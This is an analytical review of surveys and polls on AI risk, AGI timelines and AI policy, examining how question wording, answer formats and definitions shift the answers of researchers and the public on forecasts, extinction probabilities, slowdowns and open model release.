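The numbers below are rough judgements, because none of the surveys here includes a factor analysis of the same people's answers on all five of Dahlgren's subjects.

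| Population | Axes that seem necessary | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Two: overall concern about AI, and how far to regulate it. Expectations about what AI will do may be a third. | Rafe and colleagues; Brauner and colleagues |
| AI researchers | Three: danger (from tool to agent), expected benefits, and whether AGI is coming. Moral status may be a fourth. | Field; O'Donovan and colleagues |
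| AI safety specialists | At least four: overall risk, timeline, and two or more for threat model. | The 2020 survey of scenarios; the 2026 survey of leaders |

The public's views may seem to fit on fewer axes partly because pollsters have asked about fewer subjects. The Pew questions that Rafe and colleagues used include nothing about extinction, AGI or open weights. People who have hardly thought about a subject may also answer from a general feeling about AI, which makes their opinions look more consistent than they are.

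Dahlgren's three belief axes are a reasonable start for specialists, but her threat-model axis needs replacing. Asking people to pick the most likely scenario from a list of four or five would preserve distinctions that a scale from misuse to misalignment loses. The answer would not be a number between −1 and 1, so it couldn't be an axis on her plot, but it could set the colour of each person's point.

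There is less evidence on her two policy questions. Field's results suggest that experts' answers to a question about slowing down would largely follow their beliefs about danger, while the Pew data suggest that regulation is more of a separate subject for the public. Openness is the least certain of the five. O'Donovan and colleagues found that most researchers want advanced models to be open source, but didn't define the term or report whether the people who agreed were more or less worried than the rest.

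## Wording experiments on timelines and on the probability of catastrophe

A researcher can test how much the wording of a question matters by giving different versions to groups chosen at random. The groups' beliefs then differ only by chance, so any difference between their answers that is larger than chance would explain must come from the wording.

AI Impacts has tested different wordings on a large scale in its surveys of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of the October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at one of six leading venues. At each stage, the questionnaire randomly selected which version of a question each person saw. According to AI Impacts, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, on average, so the groups stayed comparable. The organisers had also taken care with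 the wording, asking test respondents to think aloud about what the questions meant.

### All tasks or all occupations

One group of 1,714 respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 forecast the full automation of labour, when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility rather than adoption. The combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

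These answers are hard to reconcile because the second date is 69 years later than the first. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, and the second date should be about the same as the first, or earlier.

Grace and colleagues don't know why, and point out that the two groups' questions differed in more than the noun. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupations group first forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last automated and forecast that too. Someone who has just imagined the hardest job to automate has a vivid reason to give a late date. The experiment therefore compares two whole blocks of questions, and anyone who copies a question into a short set without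 the questions before it may get different answers.

The gap has appeared in every round:

| Answers collected | 50% chance of all tasks | 50% chance of all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from the newest round, published in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the figures. It adds that people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. The answers were also more than 18 months old when published, so they may not reflect what researchers think now.

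Between 2016 and 2024 the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations both moved earlier. The tasks forecast moved by 19 years, about a third of the smallest gap in the table. Someone who compared the 2016 answer for tasks with the 2024 answer for occupations would wrongly conclude that researchers had pushed human-level AI back by 37 years.

Each of these years is when an average curve reached 50%, not the answer of a typical respondent. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs, then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. If half of a group were certain of AGI by 2030 and half were certain that it wouldn't come this century, the average curve would reach 50% in 2030, although nobody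 in the group would have given a probability of 50%.

### A year or a probability

The 2023 survey also varied how people gave their timelines. Half the respondents saw fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until a milestone would have each probability of being reached. The others saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave the probability of reaching the milestone within each.

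A person with a settled view would give equivalent answers whether asked for years or for probabilities. Someone who says there is a 50% chance within 20 years should also say that the chance will reach 50% in 20 years. But for machines that can do all tasks, people who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The difference was in the same direction in 2016 and 2022.

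The survey doesn't show the cause. The periods offered may suggest what a normal answer looks like, so a form that mentions 50 years would make a distant date seem reasonable. Or people may avoid giving high probabilities, which would make their curves rise slowly.

A third method asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, instead of asking for a forecast. If a third of the distance had been covered in ten years, the rest would take another twenty at that rate. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years from the two versions of the tasks question combined and far below the 93 years for all occupations.

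Two of the question sets described earlier differ in the way this experiment tested. Dahlgren asks for a year, while Bensinger's snapshot asks for the probability of STEM+ AI by 2035 and by 2100. Even if both used the same definition, people would probably seem to have shorter timelines on Dahlgren's form.

Seventeen years is a large effect compared with many differences between people. Among the leaders in existential risk surveyed in February 2026, the middle half of the dates for AGI spanned five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports three groups' forecasts of when AI will complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median forecast was 2028 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments), 2030 for AI experts and 2037 for the public,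 so the largest gap between groups was nine years.

But the wording may double people's timelines rather than add a fixed number of years. If so, it would add only four years for someone who expects AGI in four, and forty for someone who expects it in forty. A group with short timelines could then use either version without much confusion.

### Three questions about extinction

Each respondent in 2023 also received one of three questions about the worst outcomes. About half saw a general version asking for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A quarter saw a version in which the cause was human inability to control advanced AI systems. The remaining quarter saw the general version with a 100-year time limit.

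| Version | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| General, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second row looks illogical. The median probability of extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though loss of control is only one of those routes. Psychologists have found the same pattern on other topics, where a specific story can seem more likely than the broader event that contains it.

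However, the medians exaggerate the difference. For the general version, the median was 5% although 47% of people gave 10% or more, so at most 3% chose a number in between. People answer in round numbers, so if a few move from 5% to 10%, the median doubles. The shares in the last column differ by only four points between the general and loss-of-control versions, and with groups of this size, chance alone could produce a gap of nearly five. The ten-point gap between the second and third versions is too large for chance alone to explain. Part of that gap makes sense, since a time limit should lower the probability.

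The same arithmetic applies to the newest headline figure. Portfolio reports that the median for the general version rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in December 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% went from about 47% to 51%. A small shift in opinion was enough to double the median because that share was already close to half.

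A change of answer format had a larger effect than any of these changes in phrasing. Nearly every respondent also divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of machines that can do all tasks, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The mean for "extremely bad" was 9%, against 16.2% for the general extinction question. The wording should have pushed the answer up, because the question assumes that such machines will exist and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. People may give the worst outcome a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they think only about the worst.

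Some wording changes don't affect people's answers. On a question about how much society should prioritise safety research, half the respondents saw an extra example about biased AI, and their answers were no different from those of the other half.

Differences between people are much larger than these effects. In the 2024 survey, about half the researchers gave less than 10%, while 26% gave at least 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% on an adapted version of the general question before the event began, 34 points above the AI researchers' mean in 2023. Some of this gap comes from wording, because the Harvard version added a remark about "unimpeded" development and offered ranges to choose from. The audience also answered more than two years later. But they had chosen to attend an event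 on AI risk, and nothing in the AI Impacts experiments suggests that wording of this kind moves a mean by 34 points.

So researchers can use a rough question, in any of these versions, to separate people who are very worried from people who are barely worried, but not to separate those who put the probability of catastrophe at 5% from those who put it at 10%.

### Percentages and very small risks

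All these versions ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't reveal errors that the format causes. AI Impacts acknowledges the worry that people with little practice in probability say "5%" when they mean something much smaller, such as 0.01% or even 0.000001%. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He thought his institute's figures for extinction could be too high or too low.

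Asking for a percentage makes this error more likely. Someone who answers in whole percentages can't give a number between 0% and 1%, so if they believe the risk is one in 10,000, they must either answer 0% or overstate the risk a hundredfold. Many people will also see 1% as just a way to write "very unlikely".

A questioner could instead ask for odds of "1 in X", after giving examples of rare events. The chance of throwing six dice and getting six sixes is about 1 in 47,000, and a person who has just read this may realise that they meant something like that when they said 1%. But a list of tiny probabilities also suggests that the right answer is tiny, just as a percentage scale suggests that it lies somewhere between 1 and 100. If estimates fell sharply after people saw the list, this would prove that at least one format distorts their beliefs, but not that the lower figure is the true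 one.

How much this matters depends on how the answers are used. On Dahlgren's scale from −1 to 1, using the simple conversion described earlier, the gap between one in 10,000 and 1% is 0.02, which is too small to see and would barely change an average. But anyone who cares about ratios would be badly misled. Karger's institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one sceptical of AI risk and one concerned about it, whose estimates were 0.1% and 25%, a 250-fold difference. If the sceptics had been limited to whole percentages and had rounded up, the difference would have been only 25-fold.

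The AI Impacts surveys ask how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserves, which doesn't require respondents to give a number. In 2024, 83% of researchers said that AI making it easy to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% or less said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. But Grace and colleagues point out that people might call a scenario concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both. A sceptic who thinks extinction would be terrible but is almost impossible could give the same answer as someone who expects it.

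### AGI on several definitions, and for some people already here

Current forecasts also depend on the definition used. In July 2026, the community forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The second question sets a higher standard, which includes assembling a model car from written instructions. The Forecasting Research Institute used an even stricter definition, which requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among its experts and 2047 among its superforecasters.

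The earliest and latest of these dates are 22 years apart, though the definition isn't the only thing that changes. The institute asked people to assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert put the chance of that at 80%. If half of this 80% falls before 2050, the probability of AGI by 2050 without that assumption is about 40%. Asking when AGI becomes more likely than not, without the assumption, would therefore give a year after 2050.

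Forecasts also depend on who answers. The leaders in existential risk had a median of 2033, while the institute's experts had a median of 2050. The leaders' definition of AGI doesn't require AI to master every occupation, but unlike the institute's, it includes physical work. Differences between people can evidently be as large as differences between definitions, and a listener who hears only "2033" or "2050" can't tell which is responsible.

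A newer difficulty is that some people think AGI already exists. insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, reports that when OpenAI released its Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might mark the start of the AGI era. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Of the researchers polled, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% said that nobody can build it.

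With so few respondents, the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 30%, but even 14% is too many people to leave out. A form that asks how many years remain gives them no distinct answer. If they write "0" or the current year, their answer looks the same as that of someone who expects AGI by December. The form therefore needs an "already" option, as well as a "never" option for sceptics.

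People who choose "already" may differ from others only in how they use the term "AGI". Two researchers could agree on what Astra can do and what will follow, yet one might call it AGI while the other waits for a system that can also run a company, and says 2040. They would be at opposite ends of a timeline axis. Choosing a milestone that few people think has passed helps to avoid this problem. In the same poll, only 5.9% said that superintelligence exists, defined as AI that considerably surpasses the best human experts in a wide range of fields. Dahlgren's main wording, transformative AI, is also less prone to the problem than her alternative wording about AGI, because a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would be hard to miss.

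### Whether unstable answers measure anything

If surrounding questions can shift the forecast date of human-level AI by 69 years, a sceptic may conclude that respondents had no date in mind and invented one on the spot. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys. Some results from AI Impacts also support the sceptic. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 5%, the same as everyone else. As AI Impacts argues, this shows that worried volunteers didn't inflate the figure, but 5% is also what one would expect from people who have no opinion and want a small, round, nonzero number.

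The usual defence is that a question can produce answers that are too high or too low and still rank people correctly. For example, if asking for a probability instead of a year doubled everyone's timeline, the person with the shortest timeline would still have the shortest.

Random assignment can't confirm that people would keep the same order under both wordings, because each person saw only one version. It measures the average effect but not how the effect varies from person to person. Suppose three people, if asked for a year, would name dates 10, 20 and 40 years away. If the other version doubled each timeline, they would say 20, 40 and 80, and their order would be unchanged. If it affected only the first person, they might say 80, 20 and 40. The average is about 47 years in both cases, but in the second case the person with the shortest timeline now has the longest.

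Steady results from year to year don't show that the questions measure people's views well. The forecast for all tasks was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) found 2060 among researchers newly contacted in 2019. A good measurement would give steady averages, but so would people picking dates at random from the same range.

Consistent differences between groups are better evidence, since random answers wouldn't produce them. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected machines to match people at all tasks significantly sooner than those with a degree from North America. In Bensinger's survey of specialists, the average risk given by people from his institute was nearly four times that given by people from OpenAI. The answers also respond to events. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years closer,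 a change large enough to be visible despite the wording effect. Even the version that produces late dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 (34 years) than the two versions combined had given in 2022 (37 years).

This supports using a fixed question to compare groups. For individuals, the best evidence comes from Karger's sceptical and concerned participants, who hardly converged after spending perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, including each other's arguments. If the gap between 0.1% and 25% had been mostly noise, the two groups should have moved closer together when they reconsidered. But these were 22 people from opposite ends of the range, so the result is little evidence of whether a question can reliably order two people who answer 5% and 15%.

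The AI Impacts surveys allow a better test of the middle of the range. Nearly everyone answered two differently worded questions about catastrophe, the one with five outcomes and one of the three about extinction. A high correlation between the two answers would mean that respondents rank in much the same order under either wording. However, the correlation could be inflated because people may remember their first answer.

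Even if a change of wording preserves the order of people's answers, that helps only when everyone answers the same version. Suppose about two-thirds of people give timelines within a factor of two of the middle one, say between 12 and 48 years when the middle is 24. Suppose also that half the people are asked for a year and half for a probability, and that the second version doubles every answer. On a scale where each doubling is one step, the difference in wording accounts for a fifth of the variance. Mixing the questions about tasks and occupations, with forecasts 24 and 93 years away, would raise this to about half. People who compare dates for "AGI" in conversation, each with their own definition, are also mixing versions, and they don't know who is using which.

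## Opinion polls on slowing AI and on releasing its models

Policy questions come in even more versions than questions about timelines. Pollsters ask Americans whether they would support a pause, whether AI is developing too fast, whether companies should have to show they can control a superintelligence before building it, and whether the government should regulate AI more. Large majorities say yes to all four.

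The results on a pause come from Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked the question about pace, and Labow (2026) reports on it in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The statement about control comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The regulation question comes from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), for which the University of Georgia interviewed Georgia voters.

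| Pollster and date | Sample | Question in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Should there be a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place? | 67% for, 16% against, 17% not sure |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
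| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Agree or disagree: developers must show that they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it. | 82% agree, 8% disagree, 10% not sure |
| University of Georgia, October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Should the government do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves? | Nearly 70% want the government to do more |

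These four questions don't measure the same opinion. Someone who expects developers to demonstrate control next year and wants superintelligence immediately afterwards can agree with the AI Policy Institute's statement, and so can someone who thinks control is impossible and wants a permanent ban. Support is probably lower without the condition. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI, and "over half" probably means less than 82%.

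Wording is only one possible cause of the gap between 64% and 82%, because the polls differ in other ways too. Verasight interviewed people more than a year before AP-NORC did, and the Georgia poll covered only one state. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that people sign up for, while AP-NORC recruits its panel by random sampling. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* also describes the institute as a non-profit that advocates "a more cautious path".

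### Formats that raise support

Some people tend to agree with almost any statement, perhaps out of politeness or because disagreeing takes more thought. Psychologists call this acquiescence. An October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults gives an idea of its size (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). Respondents rated the statement that using AI in science and technology will make life better for the average person, and the statement that it will make life worse. While 45.4% agreed with "better", only 34.6% disagreed with "worse". Similarly, 34.9% agreed with "worse" and only 25.9% disagreed with "better".

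If people treated the two statements as opposites, the numbers in each pair would be about equal, so the agree side seems to gain around ten points. Some of that gain may reflect sincere views, because a person can expect AI to improve life in some ways and worsen it in others. Even if acquiescence accounted for ten points of the AI Policy Institute's 82%, a large majority would remain.

A common remedy for people agreeing with every statement is to include one that points the other way. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does this for one of its two policy scales. It measures support for slowing AI by averaging three ratings from 1 to 7, after reversing the rating for a statement that opposes regulation that slows AI. A person who strongly agrees with all three statements scores (7 + 7 + 1) ÷ 3 = 5 instead of 7. The paper's other policy scale, on banning advanced AI, has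 three statements in favour of bans and none against, so the same person would score 7 on it and seem keener on a ban than on a slowdown.

One-sided introductions can also raise support. Verasight first tells respondents that some experts have proposed a pause, and mentions nobody who opposes one. In the June survey, whose full wording is in AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. Support ranged from 55% to 71% for several other proposals, including safety tests and shared international standards, where respondents first read what supporters and critics say. But these are different proposals, and people may like some of them less.

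A split-sample experiment would show how much each feature matters, but such experiments on slowing AI are hard to find. The closest is a set of questions in which the institute compared the same ban with different alternatives. The ban would make it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research had proved it safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory safety measures, which the survey called "regulatory guardrails", to the ban by 66% to 21%.

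All the respondents apparently answered both questions. If so, at least 42% of them (63 − 21), or two-thirds of the ban's supporters, did not choose it when guardrails were also an option. A journalist could truthfully report support for the ban as 63% or 21%. The lower figure is also biased, because the guardrails option includes preventing AI from evading human control. Anyone who believes guardrails can do this has little reason to want a ban as well.

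Many polls leave out a middle option. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% of Americans would prefer companies to take their time with AI and avoid errors, even if that delays breakthroughs, while 23% want speed even if it leads to mistakes. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that about eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. In both polls the two answers account for everyone, so people content with the current pace seem to have had to choose one of them.

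The usual question about the pace of AI has a middle option, but only some pollsters add "not sure". The table includes a January Fox News poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*; Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*; and a survey of 6,594 people by Blue Rose Research (2026). The full AP-NORC figures come from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

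| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | Right pace | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% | None reported |
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Blue Rose Research, March | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | None reported |

In the two polls with a "not sure" option, fewer people said "right pace" or "too slow", but about as many said "too fast". One explanation is that people without a firm opinion choose "right pace" when they can't say they are unsure. In that case, adding a "not sure" option would have little effect on the "too fast" share, though only randomly assigning respondents to the two formats could confirm this.

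The share still varies between polls. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for an Economist/YouGov poll in May, while *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports half of voters in September. Differences in date, sample and wording could all have contributed to the gap.

### Several policies called a slowdown

"Too fast" also leaves open what anyone should do about it. By autumn 2026 people used "slowdown" for at least three quite different policies.

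In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter supporting an international effort to pace AI development. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its own training for two weeks. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could be forced to dissolve.

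A person can favour one of these policies and reject another. Someone who fears that China would pull ahead if America slowed down alone might welcome an international effort but oppose the Sanders bill. The bill does direct the United States to seek international agreements, but its domestic pause could begin without them. An engineer might want OpenAI to stop training a model that misbehaves, but distrust any legal definition of which models are dangerous. Sanders's office takes roughly the opposite view. It notes that companies have said they would pause if their technology outran their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up.

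People who support both halves of the bill might still disagree about what it covers. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar) counts a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which is close to some definitions of AGI. A supporter who thinks AGI already exists, as some of the researchers in the Cybernews poll do, could conclude that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, while another might have in mind a machine far more capable than any human.

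The polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. But the question combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so a person who wanted only the pause had no accurate answer.

The word "superintelligence" has since become less clear. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that President Donald Trump directed his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents, because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. If that usage spreads, some people will think a question about banning superintelligence is about banning AI.

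### Why regulation doesn't measure pace

Dahlgren's question about how heavily the government should regulate AI is meant to capture views on a slowdown, but legislators have proposed plenty of regulation that would hardly affect the pace of AI development. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams contrasts with the Sanders bill, would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Making these measures mandatory would be heavier regulation, but a company could comply and train its next model just as quickly.

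A government could also intervene heavily to speed AI up. It could take over the leading companies, build their data centres and order them to beat China. A supporter of this plan might truthfully answer "very heavily" and end up beside Sanders on Dahlgren's plot.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people how far they agree, on a scale from 1 to 7, that AI "requires regulation". The answers help show whether people want any rules, but the supporter of the takeover, a privacy campaigner and someone who wants a worldwide halt could all answer 7.

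Polls on data centres show more support for regulating them than for slowing their construction. In December 2025, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument that America should build more data centres to boost its economy and compete with China. The reply that builders should protect consumers and the environment beat the argument by 44 points, while the reply that America should slow or stop construction beat it by only 4. The second reply also included a complaint that data centres make billionaires richer, so attitudes to slowing may not explain the whole difference.

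In a September 2026 survey of 2,051 adults, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found wide support for slowing AI and very little for stopping it. More people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it, but most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. A person could consistently hold both views by wanting both countries to slow down with America ahead, or by wanting strict rules on how people use AI and rapid progress in building it. A single question about the strength of regulation can't distinguish these positions.

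Support for regulation also depends on the drawbacks mentioned in the question. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might let countries like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43%, strict regulation for 33%, and 23% weren't sure. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between guardrails and no regulation, without mentioning a foreign rival, 78% chose guardrails and 8% chose no regulation. The different alternatives may explain part of this gap, since limited regulation is more attractive than none.

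People who want AI regulated disagree about who should do it. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, 28% of voters chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. Someone who trusts the industry to regulate itself may say AI should be regulated "heavily" and still oppose every AI bill in Congress.

### Releasing, requiring and forbidding

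Few polls cover the open release of AI models. TIME reports that one by the AI Policy Institute in June 2024 suggested voters were broadly sceptical of open-source AI. Researchers may lean in favour of it, judging by the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, though the two groups answered different questions.

Dahlgren's question covers only compulsory release, so a "no" is weak evidence of support for a ban. A government could also make the publication of model weights optional, or allow it only under certain conditions, such as after a safety test or for models below a certain level of capability.

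Another question in the 2024 poll mixed openness with pace. Respondents chose between moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI and a "careful controlled approach" that prevents the release of tools terrorists and foreign adversaries could use. The careful option was chosen by 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans. But people who want to develop AI quickly and keep it private would agree with only half of either option, as would people who want to develop it slowly and publish everything.

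Polls on export controls provide indirect evidence of views on open weights. In June 2026, 64% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents supported restrictions on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, and 16% opposed them. People in those countries can download published weights, so supporters of these restrictions have a reason to oppose publishing the weights of powerful models. The question didn't mention this consequence, and some supporters may have been thinking only of chips.

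Openness is also separate from public ownership, since a state-owned lab could keep its weights secret and a private company could publish its own. Dahlgren's two versions of the centralisation question, one about compulsory open-sourcing and one about state ownership of the leading labs, therefore measure different things. Someone who thinks the public should own the models and be able to use them freely could want both.

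People can worry about concentrated power without supporting open weights. In May 2026, CBS News found that big majorities of Americans thought AI companies were encouraging people to use AI partly to gain more power for themselves. People who think this might prefer to break the companies up, tax them or have the government supervise them. Publishing the weights would weaken the companies' control but might not end their dominance, because running a very large model for millions of people takes data centres that few organisations can afford.

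### Why people with the same risk estimate disagree about release

Publishing a model's weights spreads its dangerous abilities, and the developer can't recall the copies. But publishing also limits how much control a few firms have over AI. Whether a person thinks release raises or lowers the total risk therefore depends on which danger they think is greater.

Suppose a biologist and a historian both give a 10% chance of catastrophe. The biologist puts 8 percentage points on terrorists using AI to engineer a pathogen and 2 on a small group using AI to seize power. The historian reverses these numbers. Both think publishing the weights of the best models would double the risk from pathogens and halve the risk of a power grab.

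| | Risk if models stay closed | Risk if developers publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biologist | 8% + 2% = 10% | 16% + 1% = 17% |
| Historian | 2% + 8% = 10% | 4% + 4% = 8% |

The biologist should oppose release and the historian should support it, although they have the same P(doom) and agree about the effects of publication. A good question about threat models would predict their answers, but Dahlgren's would not because both of them fear "bad actors".

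Even a detailed threat model isn't always enough. The biologist might come to believe that terrorists would steal closed models or get around their safeguards anyway, so publication would raise the risk from pathogens by only a tenth. The total risk after release would then be 8.8% + 1% = 9.8%, slightly less than with closed models. The biologist would have a reason to switch to supporting release without changing any estimate of today's risk.

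### Can beliefs about risk predict policy answers?

Among the American public, beliefs about risk seem to be a poor guide to policy preferences, so questions about policy aren't redundant.

In October 2026, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported on an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. AP-NORC had just found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast. If the two samples are comparable, then even if everyone in the first group also belonged to the second, another 31% of adults would think AI was developing too fast without seeing a high risk of extinction, almost half of all who think it is developing too fast.

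Many of these people probably have other reasons. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone like him may want a slowdown as much as Sanders does, even with a very low P(doom).

Fear doesn't reliably lead to support for a slowdown either. In the September CBS poll, most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and most thought the United States should develop AI faster than China. Some people must have held both opinions, since each was held by a majority of the same sample. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 48.6% rated AI in the top two categories of risk to society, and 61.2% supported research involving it. These shares add up to 109.8%,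 so at least 9.8% gave both answers. This is weaker evidence than the CBS result, because people can support research that involves AI and still want to slow the most advanced systems.

Values and trust help explain the difference. AP-NORC found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competition with countries like China highly important. In a CBS poll in May, two-thirds of Americans said government policy probably or certainly wouldn't make sure people used AI appropriately. Someone who believes this may think AI is very dangerous and still see little point in a law.

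Earlier surveys differ on how closely people's policy views follow their beliefs about AI. In the Pew data, concern about AI was only weakly associated with opinions on regulation, but in Field's survey, experts' views on when to build AGI closely followed their beliefs about it. This may be because experts have had more time to bring their policy views into line with their beliefs. It may also be because Field asked specifically about AGI, while Pew asked about AI in general.

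Even among experts, asking directly about a slowdown would add information. Suppose true views on disempowerment and on a slowdown have a correlation of 0.6, and each question has a reliability of 0.5. Answers about disempowerment would then leave 82% of the variance in views on a slowdown unexplained (1 − 0.6² × 0.5), while answers to a direct question would leave 50%. A question about a slowdown is therefore worth including, provided that it names a policy rather than asking about regulation in general.

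Nobody seems to have published a correlation between support for releasing models and estimates of risk. It could be close to zero even among people who have thought hard about the subject, because the same level of fear leads the biologist to oppose release and the historian to support it.

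## Forecasting studies: which questions separate the worried from the unworried

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked small groups to argue for weeks about why their estimates of AI risk differ, whereas pollsters usually get a few minutes of each respondent's time. The groups were too small and unusual to represent anyone else, but few other studies followed up the same people's answers so thoroughly. This makes them useful for finding which questions expose a disagreement and which hide it.

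### A tournament that changed few minds

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change, and they had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophe, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

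Yet the two groups often agreed about the near future. The experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. A reader could not tell from those dates that one group thought extinction was eight times as likely as the other did.

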